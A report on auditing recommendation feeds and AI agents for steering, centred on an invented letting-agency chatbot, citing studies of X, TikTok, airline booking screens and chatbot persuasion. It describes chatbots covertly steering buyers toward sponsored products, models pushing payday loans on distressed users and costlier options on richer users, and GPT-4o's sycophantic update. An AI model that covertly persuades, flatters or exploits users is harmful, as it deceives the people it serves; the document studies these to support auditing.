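In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that 4,965 active American users completed that summer. About three quarters of them had been using the algorithmic feed. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, so some users switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they already had.

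The table shows how people who switched differed from those who started on the same feed and stayed on it, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Is negative about Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

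All four differences after switching on are significant at the 5% level, and none of the differences after switching off are. Across all the questions on policy and current news, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Switching it off moved people 0.017 standard deviations in the same direction, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the estimate is precise enough to rule out a full return to the earlier views. Neither switch changed which party people supported, or affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the other.

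The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6% in the chronological feed to 17.1% in the algorithmic one, and cut the share from news organisations from 26.7% to 11.3%. The researchers think the effect lasted because users acted on what they saw. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. If these users had gone back to the chronological feed, the share of its posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than for people who had stayed on it throughout. Users who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they had already chosen.

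The difference between switching on and switching off may have other causes. The researchers couldn't randomise which feed people used before the experiment. People already on the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated, and they may also have cared more about controlling what they read. The difference remained after the researchers weighted the two groups to match on known characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured. Only 1,206 participants started on the chronological feed. The researchers also had to rely on most participants' own reports that they had stayed on their assigned feed.

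### Why Meta's experiments found no such effect

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier and much larger experiment that seemed to show that feed algorithms have no political effect. During the 2020 US election, the researchers moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Meta, which owns both platforms, collaborated on the research but could not censor the findings.

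People on the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and those on Facebook saw less content that was uncivil. Yet their political attitudes, knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly over three months.

This result is compatible with the one from X. Both teams switched the algorithm off and found no significant change in political attitudes, but only Gauthier and colleagues also switched it on. Meta's participants had already used the algorithmic feed, so any accounts it had led them to follow remained in their chronological feeds. The platforms, the years and some of the questions also differed. Both experiments measured polarisation and found no effect on it. The changes on X were in attitudes to policy and current news, where people may be easier to persuade.

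A finding of "no significant effect" can also be consistent with a sizeable effect. In a blog post, tecunningham (2023) calculates that Meta's feed experiments could rule out effects on affective polarisation of more than about 0.03 standard deviations, measured after six weeks on average. Affective polarisation in the US rose by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, or just under 0.03 a year, so the experiments could have missed an effect as large as a year's national increase. In the same post, tecunningham estimates that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure, but doubts that social media caused most of the rise, because polarisation had been growing for two decades before these platforms existed and many other countries show no similar trend.

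Detecting small effects takes a long experiment with many people. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues had 9,386 people spend six months using a browser extension that could reorder their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds. A control group kept the normal ranking, while the others got one of five alternatives, such as a feed that favoured posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats. On average, the alternatives reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap in people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, which is how much it has grown, on average, every two and a half years in recent decades.

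The sample-size formula for matched tests requires about 21,500 people per group to detect a difference of 0.027 between two groups of separate users. Stray and colleagues needed fewer because they also used each person's answers from before the experiment. Even so, 17,095 people installed the extension, and the last survey got only 3,739 responses.

All these experiments changed the feeds of a small share of users, while everybody else's posts stayed much the same. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that such experiments miss a second effect, which is that people also learn from the ranking what to post. Similarly, if the rental agent mentioned furnished flats first for long enough, landlords might start furnishing their flats, and an experiment on individual enquirers wouldn't detect the change.

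### Audits that gave different answers three years later

In January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues tried to repeat two earlier sock-puppet audits of TikTok. The work took about nine person-months. One team had published incomplete code, and the link to the other team's code no longer worked. TikTok had redesigned its pages, and about a quarter of the items in the feed were now advertisements. The company banned five of the bots towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards.

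The feeds had also become more varied. Two bots that behaved identically saw videos whose hashtags overlapped by 10% on average, compared with 35% in one of the original audits. An auditor who used the older figure as a baseline would have mistaken ordinary variation for personalisation.

The main finding had also changed. In the original audits, following an account affected the feed most, while watching a video had about as much influence as liking one. In 2025, watching had the strongest effect. The algorithm may have changed, but the researchers found another possible explanation when they requested the bots' records from TikTok. The records contained almost every video the bots had watched, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. The same was true of ordinary accounts that used only the website. The algorithm may never have received the likes and follows whose influence the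 researchers were trying to measure.

The apparent size of location's effect also depended on how the researchers measured similarity. With a strict measure of hashtag overlap, feeds from different countries were about ten times less similar than feeds within the US. When the researchers counted any shared hashtag as a match, similarity was about 65% between countries and 80% to 90% within the US.

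A finding can go out of date within weeks of publication. The study of posts that conflict with users' values covered 715 people, according to IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report also quotes Nikita Bier, a former head of product at X, as saying the company had since changed its algorithm and cut such recommendations by about 90%.

### Whether users can change what they see

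Gradual effects would be less worrying if users could easily correct their feeds. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, used matched accounts to test whether they can on TikTok's mobile app. They recorded the data that one account sent as videos played, then sent the same data from new accounts. TikTok treated the new accounts as if they had the same viewing history, so the researchers could use each one differently from then on.

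In a test with cooking videos, accounts that kept watching them got a feed that was 30.5% cooking. Skipping the videos reduced this share to 16%, and marking them "Not Interested" reduced it to 4.75%, about the same as for an account with no history. But users have to open the Share menu or press and hold on a video to find the "Not Interested" option.

The improvement didn't always last. In 15 trials on cooking, fitness and sports betting, accounts rejected a topic for 200 videos and then began watching it again. In 11 of the 15 trials, accounts that had rejected the topic by skipping then saw significantly more of it than clones that kept skipping. For accounts that had used the "Not Interested" option, this happened in five trials. Some of this is reasonable, because watching cooking videos again signals new interest. But a person trying to avoid betting videos may not want one lapse to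 cancel 200 rejections.

The letting company could run a similar test in which an enquirer asks the agent to stop suggesting furnished flats and later asks a single question about one. The tester then counts how many furnished flats the agent suggests over the following weeks.

### Lessons that carry over to agents

**An audit should separate the agent's push from the user's choice.** An investigator can load an enquirer's first ten messages into several copies of the agent. One copy then receives the messages she really sent next, while another talks to a simulated enquirer who accepts every suggestion. If the simulated enquirer ends up with more expensive flats than the real one, the agent is probably pushing people towards them. This comparison works best over a few exchanges, because the real messages will soon stop fitting what the copy writes. The investigator should also run a copy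 with an empty memory, because the agent may have influenced the first ten messages.

**An audit should measure for as long as the outcome takes.** For the rental agent, this is the 90 days an enquirer has to sign a lease. Speeding up a conversation helps find faults, but it leaves out the waiting, when real people forget viewings or rent elsewhere.

**Effects may outlast their cause.** If the company stops its agent from listing furnished flats first, people who have already learned from the agent that flats cost £1,200 a month may go on searching for flats at that price. If the company checked only these enquirers, it would see little change and might conclude that the order had never mattered. It would learn more by assigning new enquirers at random to the old order or the new one. Correcting the agent also does nothing for people who have already signed a lease.

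**Audits need repeating** because a change of model, instructions or tools can invalidate an old result, even between rounds of continuous monitoring. The company should keep the test cases, the code, the agent's full replies and the version of every component, so that a later investigator can tell whether the agent or the test changed. That investigator should remeasure the noise floor in each audit and check that the agent received the intended signals.

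### Where an agent differs from a feed

A feed is a visible list, so researchers can save the first 100 posts and count them. An agent's answer is usually prose, so an auditor has to score the wording as well as count the items. Order can still matter, as it does for shopping agents, but two replies to someone looking for a flat can mention the same flats in the same order and make very different impressions. One might describe a flat as "small but close to the station" and the other as "close to the station but small".

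Agents also lack an obvious baseline to compare them with. The experiments on X and Meta's platforms could compare the algorithm with a chronological feed, a simple alternative that users already understood. A conversation about renting a flat has no equivalent, so the investigator has to build one, such as a list of every suitable flat sorted by price, or replies from a good human clerk. The size of the effect she finds will depend on which baseline she chooses.

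A recommender mostly leaves the next step to the user, who can scroll past a post or decline to follow an account. An agent can take the next step itself, such as booking a viewing, sending a form or passing a request to another department. It can change an outcome without changing anyone's mind, so the small shifts in opinion that researchers found on social media are a poor guide to how large an agent's effects will be.

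An agent also works for a particular person or firm. The rental agent works for the letting company, while an enquirer might use her own agent to search for flats. If her agent kept showing her expensive furnished flats after she had asked for the cheapest suitable one, it would be failing at its task, and an auditor could establish this from her instructions and the flats available that day. If the company's agent did the same, it might be doing what the company asked, so the auditor would need to know the agent's instructions as well as what it showed her.

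## What audits of search and sales steering teach

If the rental agent pushes everyone towards furnished flats because the company earns more on them, comparing users will not reveal it. The investigator has to show that the company's profit, rather than the user's needs, shaped what the agent suggested. Regulators have faced this problem with ranked lists since the 1980s.

### Flights, votes and shopping results

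In the early 1980s, travel agents sold more than half of US airline tickets, by revenue, through computer systems that mostly belonged to airlines. These airlines "biased" the screens to favor their own flights. The Seventh Circuit's *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985) gives a hypothetical example. A customer wants to fly from Denver to New York at about noon. Frontier has a flight at noon and United has one at 12:25. United's system adds 30 minutes to Frontier's departure time when it sorts the flights, so United's flight comes first.

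The screen still showed the true times, so an alert travel agent wouldn't be fooled. But it showed only eight flights at a time, and a more convenient flight could be on the next screen, which the agent might never open. The court thought the advantage looked small but noted that it was apparently worth millions of dollars to the owners. Each travel agency also relied mainly on one system, according to the Department of Transportation, so its staff had little chance to notice that another system listed the flights differently.

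This bias was easy to prove because anyone could compare the order on the screen with the timetable. GAO's *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the biased screens listed the owners' flights first. Rules issued in 1984 stopped the owners from ranking flights by airline. The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) records that the government ended most of its rules on booking systems that year. Current US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require a system that favours certain airlines to say so at the top of each page of results.

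The best-known evidence on search engines comes from experiments on voters. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports experiments in which 4,556 undecided voters in the US and India used a mock search engine. Everyone could open the same pages, but each voter saw them in an order that favoured one candidate, the other or neither. Biased rankings raised support for the favoured candidate by 20% or more. This increase is relative, so if 50 people in 100 supported a candidate before the search, at least 60 did afterwards.

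Critics objected that most of the American participants knew little about the candidates, who were running in an Australian election, and had no other source of information. The effect was smaller in India, where people were about to vote in a real election. The experiments prove that order can change preferences, because order was the only difference between the groups. They don't show that any real search engine has favoured a candidate.

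In the Google Shopping case, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for placing its own price-comparison service at the top of its search results and demoting competing services. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The Commission examined about 1.7 billion search queries and found that even the highest-ranked competitor appeared, on average, only on the fourth page. It also cited evidence that moving the first result to third place cut its clicks by about half, to show that people don't click the first result only because it is the most relevant.

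In each case, someone could record the order, compare it with a neutral one and measure what happened when it changed. A chatbot's answer also has an order, but its adjectives, caveats and tone are harder to audit because there is no neutral standard, such as a timetable, to compare them with.

### A chatbot with something to sell

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which people chose between two products while using a GPT-4 shopping assistant that subtly promoted one of them. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had promoted the other product. About 39% did not notice the steering, and it also worked on people who did. The purchases were hypothetical.

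*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book to keep from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Some used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers made one in five of the displayed books "sponsored" at random, so sponsored books were no better than the rest on average, and someone choosing blindly would pick one 20% of the time.

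| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

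The detection score is the share of books a participant named as promoted that really were, counting zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

Most of the effect came from the chatbot's wording. Persuasion raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 38.8 percentage points over the search page. Moving to a chatbot that listed sponsored books first accounted for 4.4 of those points, a difference that could be due to chance. The other 34.4 appeared when the chatbot was free to argue for the sponsored books. The share on the search page was itself indistinguishable from 20%, so order had no clear effect there. This is consistent with the airline evidence, since people probably care more about which novel they read than whether they fly at noon or 12:25.

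In the transcripts, the persuasive chatbots praised sponsored books lavishly, tied them to the reader's tastes and wrote 67 more words about each one than about its competitors. They also attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly, and this predicted a sponsored choice better than anything they wrote in favour of the sponsored books. This is only a correlation. The models chose their tactics in response to each conversation, and readers who were easier to persuade may have prompted more of these tactics. But it suggests that an auditor should read what an agent writes about the options it isn't promoting. The rental agent could call every furnished flat "lovely" to little effect, and still steer people by adding "though you would need to buy a bed" to every unfurnished one.

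Only 22.3% of participants who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and 14.6% did when the chatbot had instructions to hide it. Those who noticed were usually right about which books it was promoting. A company can't rely on complaints to reveal this sort of steering, since most customers don't notice it.

Labels helped people identify the promoted books, but the drop in sponsored choices from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label but did not treat the chatbot's arguments as advertising. A notice at the top of a list, like the one airline displays must carry, gives readers a reason to distrust the order, but it is less useful against a persuasive paragraph.

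Whether the steering harmed anyone is less clear. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that persuaded readers really wanted their books. But most participants in every condition preferred a dollar to a book with an average price of $7.40, so most can't have wanted their books much. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion condition. It fell by 1.2 points on the search page, which could be chance.

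The five models did not differ significantly, which suggests that switching models would give customers little protection. But the researchers had told the models to persuade, so the experiments show what an agent can do when given that instruction. An auditor still has to find out whether a particular company's agent has a similar instruction or behaves as if it did.

### TourMart: the same offer with two messages

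Commission gives a travel site a reason to promote some trips over others. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) proposes measuring the effect by changing only the message while keeping the traveller and the offer fixed.

1. A model acting as the travel site, with instructions to maximise commission, recommends a hotel and flight package and writes a sales message.
2. A template produces a plain message about the same package, giving only the price, the commission rate and the extras.
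3. A second model, acting as the traveller, reads each message separately and rates how well the package fits, how far it trusts the message, how risky the package seems and how urgent the decision feels.
4. A fixed formula turns the ratings into a yes or no.
5. The auditor subtracts the acceptance rate for plain messages from the rate for sales messages.

The formula accepts a package if its value minus its price, plus an adjustment for the message, reaches a required margin. The adjustment is

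budget × (0.03 × fit + 0.015 × trust − 0.025 × risk + 0.01 × urgency)

and can't exceed 5% of the budget in either direction. Suppose a traveller has a budget of $2,000 and requires a margin of $100, and the package is worth $60 more than it costs. The plain message earns full trust (1) and a fit of 0, which adds $30. The total is $90, so the traveller declines. The sales message raises the fit to 0.5, which adds another $30, and the traveller accepts. (These figures are invented.)

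Liu tested 143 such pairs. The simulated travellers accepted 56.6% of the packages after the sales message and 48.9% after the plain one, a difference of 7.69 percentage points. In 12 pairs they accepted only after the sales message, and in one pair only after the plain message. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired answers, uses only these 13 disagreements. If the messages were equally persuasive, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 1 would occur about 0.3% of the time. With a different model as the traveller, the difference was 3.5 points, but the split was 5 to 0, too few disagreements to reach significance. A later run with 270 pairs found a significant difference of 2.96 points.

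Liu proposes that a compliance report could quote the first result as "7.7 extra commission-steered recommendations per 100 paired traveler sessions". This would mislead a reader who pictured 100 ordinary customers. The figure counts extra acceptances, since the recommendation was identical in both runs, and no human took part. Liu also chose packages close to the point of acceptance, because a message worth at most 5% of the budget can't change the decision on a very good or very bad offer. If one real customer in five were that undecided, and the rest never changed their minds, the figure would be about 1.5 per 100. Nobody knows the true share. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu says the result is not direct evidence about real customers.

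The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of commission either, because the two messages differed in length and style as well as purpose. An enthusiastic message from a model with no commission incentive might also have beaten a bare template. A more competent sales model might have had a larger effect, since 55.9% of this one's messages were refusals or hedges, far above the study's limit of 20%. Some travellers saw the same package in several runs, and Liu kept only the last. Matching every run gives 409 pairs and changes the size of the effect.

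Holding the offer fixed also means that the test misses any steering in the choice of offer. If the rental agent never mentions the £1,000 flat, comparing two descriptions of the £1,200 one won't reveal the omission. The paired method is still a good way to measure the effect of wording if the control more closely matches the sales description. The rental investigator could have the same model describe the same flat at the same length, once with the company's sales instructions and once without.

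### Asking for a comparison table

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether customers can defend themselves against sponsored recommendations. It repeated an experiment from *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. In the new version, 12 models worked as assistants for a booking site with three sponsoring airlines. A user wanted to fly to Mumbai and could take a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one on a similar schedule for $500 to $700. The researchers then added one short request to the user's message and counted how often each model still recommended the sponsored flight.

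| Added request | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The title overstates what the table was shown to do. The last request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule alone had already removed nearly all of the effect. The researchers never tested a table without the rule. The request also suits flights better than flats. Two flights to Mumbai on similar schedules differ mainly in price, but someone looking for a home may have good reasons not to take the cheapest. The user's message also already contained both flights, so the model couldn't leave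 one out, whereas a rental agent could leave flats out of its table.

The site's instruction to serve only the customer was less effective than the user's request for a table. The instruction lowered GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%, while the request reduced it to zero.

The exception was a harmful product, payday loans. When a user described being in financial distress and the sponsors were payday lenders, the two OpenAI models promoted the loans in all 200 trials and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues argue that neither comparison tables nor better-informed users would help here, because a desperate person can't shop around. That is plausible, but they didn't test any of the added requests in this case. They also counted promotions by searching for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a reply warning against the loans could count as a promotion.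 They checked 30 replies by hand and estimated that this inflated the count by less than 2%, but 30 replies are too few for such a precise estimate.

Steering can also treat users unequally. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% barely changed how often it recommended the sponsored flight. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by about 80 percentage points. All ten open models recommended the expensive flight more often to users who seemed well off. If the rental agent behaves like this, it may suggest more expensive flats to a nurse who mentions her salary than to a student. An investigator who looked only for steering that affects everyone equally would miss part of the pattern.

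The measured rate of steering also depended on which language model judged the replies. Three models classified the same 1,000 replies, and they counted 47%, 65% and 71% as recommending the sponsored flight. In an early attempt, a judge model used up its word limit on hidden reasoning and returned blank verdicts, and the rate came out at 4.7%. An investigator who uses a model to decide whether the rental agent was steering should check a sample of its verdicts by hand, including the blank ones.

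### The advice that shoppers see

These experiments gave models a reason to steer. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) looked at what consumer AI services do without one. The researchers took 117 product questions that real people had asked chatbots and put each one three times to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search, which sometimes shows an AI-written summary called an AI Overview. They also sent the questions to OpenAI's and Google's models through the programming interfaces (APIs) that developers use.

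ChatGPT stated a preference in the first person, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. It called a product "best" in 73% of such answers, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for AI Overviews. But its recommendations were the least consistent. When ChatGPT answered the same question twice, about 18% of the products in the two answers appeared in both. The overlap was 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews. The true figures are somewhat higher, because "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" counted as different products.

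The study shows how easily an auditor could be wrong about commercial steering, though it didn't test for steering and its results aren't evidence of it. A chatbot that recommends a sponsor's phone once may recommend another brand in its next answer, so a single screenshot proves very little. The auditor needs enough repeats to compare how often each product appears with how often it would appear by chance or under neutral instructions.

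Testing through the API can also mislead. When asked the same question a fraction of a second apart, ChatGPT's website and its API shared only 12% of the websites they cited. Two answers from the website shared only 26%, so some of the difference is ordinary variation, but the gap between the two figures suggests that the systems also differ. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues could not confirm which model the website was using. An outside auditor of the rental agent should write to it through the same chat window or email address that enquirers use.

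### When the buyer is an agent too

An enquirer may use her own agent to look for flats, in which case the company's agent has to persuade another agent. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to study how AI agents choose products. They displayed eight products in two rows of four and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges, so they could attribute differences in what the agents bought to these features.

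All three models in the main tests chose products in the top row more often, but they favoured different columns. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the middle two. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row raised Claude's chance of selecting it about fivefold, from 4.5%. An instruction to ignore position made little difference. The preference also persisted when the agents received a plain text list instead of a web page, so it didn't depend on how the page looked.

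When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. The products were the same, but their shares of sales changed substantially. A seller or auditor who relied on measurements of the preview would have expected the wrong row to be favoured. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may have other preferences.

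Labels affected these buyers, although they hadn't clearly affected human readers. A "Sponsored" tag reduced a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%, depending on the model. An "Overall Pick" badge raised it to between 19.9% and 42.6%. Allouah and colleagues also had another model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. This significantly increased the product's share of sales in a quarter of the cases, by up to 23.6 percentage points, and made no significant difference in the rest.

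Even a buying agent with no sponsor favors some options over others. In *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), 28 models chose between real New York hotels in 3,600 tasks, with each task repeated in the opposite order. Five small models picked the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time, so whoever set the order could largely decide what they booked. The others considered the hotels' features but weighted them very differently. On the same two-hotel tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393.

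Models from the same company also differed. At a typical rate of $250 a night, GPT-5.4's willingness to pay for one extra point on a ten-point review scale was $107, compared with $222 for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for the smallest, Nano. A company that switched to a cheaper model to save on computing could therefore raise its customers' hotel bills without changing its instructions. The dollar figures depend on how the question is put. For example, Phi-4 Mini's willingness to pay fell from $1,020 to $147 when it had to reason before answering. The ranking of the models by willingness to pay was more stable.

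These tendencies complicate a comparison with an agent that has no stake in the sale. If the rental agent's model tends to favour expensive flats and the comparison agent's model tends to favour cheaper ones, the investigator will find "steering" even if the company never asked for any. The comparison agent should use the same model with the sales instructions removed. If that agent also favours the more expensive flats, enquirers still pay more, but because of the model rather than the sales instructions.

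### A steering test for the rental agent

The sponsored-book design adapts well to flats. In a test copy of the agent, the investigator randomly marks one in five suitable flats as high-profit and leaves the company's instructions in place. If profit has no influence, a marked flat will be the agent's main suggestion about 20% of the time. With the usual 5% significance threshold and 80% power, about 530 separate enquiries are enough to detect a rise to 25%. The investigator should also count the words and caveats in each flat's description, because the agent might list the flats in a fair order and still talk people out of the unmarked ones.

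Random marking detects steering only if the agent can see the profit figures. An agent told simply to promote furnished flats will do so whichever flats are marked. The investigator then needs paired runs of the same model on the same enquiries, with and without the instruction. She should compare the agent's descriptions of the flats and also its selections, which TourMart can't test because its offers are fixed.

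Outsiders can do less. An enquirer or regulator can compare the agent's suggestions with the flats advertised that day, as investigators once compared airline screens with the timetable. But advertisements don't show what the company earns on each flat, and the agent may have suggested a more expensive flat because it was a better match. Proving a motive usually requires access to the agent's instructions, the profit data or both.

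Evidence about how far people follow the agent transfers less well. The book buyers made a single low-value choice, in an experiment that typically took about 11 minutes, including the questionnaires. Somebody renting a flat for a year will probably take more care, and can see for herself at the viewing that the "bright" living room faces a wall. But a viewing can't help with a cheaper flat that the agent talked her out of seeing. She also talks to the agent many times. Salvi and colleagues note that repeated contact could build trust and strengthen persuasion, or make customers more suspicious, and none of these experiments followed anyone long enough to find out.

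## Monitoring a working agent, tracing a gap and repairing it

Matched tests and steering tests use invented cases and happen only occasionally. Real enquirers may do things that no tester thought of, so the company also has to watch how the agent treats them and keep good enough records to find the cause when something goes wrong.

### A change of tone that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

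The update had gone through OpenAI's usual checks. Its scores on standard test sets generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, judging by thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but none of the formal tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the test scores and user data, and later called this the wrong decision.

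The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. In particular, a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

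Live monitoring worked better than the tests had. The release finished on a Friday, and by Sunday early use and user feedback had shown OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and says it will block a release over poor behaviour even when the trial figures look good.

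The letting company could make the same mistake with an update that makes its agent friendlier and vaguer. Enquirers might rate each conversation more highly even though fewer of them got a flat. The company is also less likely to find out from complaints, because a vague invitation is harder to recognise than flattery.

### What to log

The log has to let an investigator compare outcomes, date any change in the agent's behaviour and run an old case again.

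| What to log | Invented example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Each action and its time | A vague invitation to view, sent on Tuesday at 14:06 | Comparing how the agent treats different people |
| Options not taken | Viewing times on Saturday at 11:00 and Monday at 17:30 were free | Finding omissions |
| Everything each component received | The enquirer's message, three stored notes and nine suitable flats | Replaying the case |
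| Versions and settings | The model, instructions, tools and degree of randomness | Linking a change in behaviour to an update |
| Final outcome | No lease after 90 days; the agent wrote last | Finding out which actions matter |

The outcome is the hardest item to get. The company knows who signed a lease with it, but not whether the others found a better flat or gave up. It could ask a random sample of them one question, such as "Did you find a flat elsewhere?" The company should also check that it can still run old versions of the model, because if a supplier withdraws one, nobody can replay the cases that version handled.

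### Comparing groups when nobody recorded them

The law may limit the company's ability to record traits such as race or religion. A matched test avoids this problem because the tester chooses the names. For real enquirers, the company can ask a random sample about their background in a separate survey and store the answers where neither the agent nor the letting staff can see them. But the people who gave up on the agent, whose answers the investigator needs most, are probably the least likely to reply.

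The company can also guess each person's group from her name, address or language. Wrong guesses mix the groups and usually make a gap look smaller. In the invented figures, 20% of the majority group and 15.5% of the minority group complete an application, a gap of 4.5 percentage points. Suppose that 80% of the people the company labels as minority really are, and so are 10% of those it labels as majority. The completion rates for the two labels are then

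labelled majority: 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 15.5% = 19.55%

labelled minority: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 15.5% = 16.4%

The measured gap is 3.15 points, or 70% of the true one (0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7). Detecting it takes about twice as many people as detecting the true gap would. If the investigator knows from the survey how often the guesses are wrong, they can divide the measured gap by 0.7 to recover the true one.

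This correction fails if the agent reacts to the same clue that the company used to guess people's backgrounds. Suppose the company guesses from names, and the agent also treats people according to their names, whatever their actual background. The measured 4.5 points is then the true gap between the two sets of names. If each label covers half of the enquirers, the gap between the real groups is only about 3.2 points, because some members of each group have names typical of the other. Dividing by 0.7 would give 6.4 points, twice the real figure. Guessing from addresses has a similar problem, since people in different areas may ask about different flats. The investigator should therefore report the results as applying to "enquirers with these names", rather than to the real groups.

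She can also leave groups aside at first and compare people by what the log already records, such as message length or language. If people who send short messages get fewer offers of viewings, the company has found a problem to fix, even before anyone knows which groups those people belong to.

### Watching every week without constant false alarms

Suppose the company checks 40 measures every week at the 5% significance level. Even if the agent treats everyone alike, the company will get about two false alarms a week (40 × 0.05), or roughly 100 a year, and staff will soon stop reading them. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure adjusts for testing many measures at once, but not for testing them again every week. Pooling all the data collected so far doesn't solve this either, because rechecking even one measure every week as the data build up gives roughly a one-in-three chance of a false alarm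 within a year.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that remains valid however often anyone looks at it. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the system is unfair. For each pair of people, one from each group, her wealth changes as follows:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ(Y₁ − Y₂)]

Y₁ and Y₂ are the two people's results on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is the share of her wealth that she stakes, which she has to choose before she sees the results. If the system is fair, Y₁ − Y₂ averages zero, so she can't expect to make money. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, her wealth then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the company can set an alarm at 20 and check it every hour for years without raising the chance of a false alarm above 5%.

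In an invented example, the rental agent proposes a fixed viewing time to 60% of majority enquirers and 45% of minority enquirers. The company pairs enquirers at random as they arrive and sets λ at 0.2. The gambler's wealth rises by 20% when only the majority enquirer gets a fixed time, falls by 20% when only the minority enquirer does, and stays the same when both get the same treatment.

| Pairs so far | Only the majority enquirer got a fixed time | Only the minority enquirer did | Wealth |
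|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17 | 9 | 3.0 |
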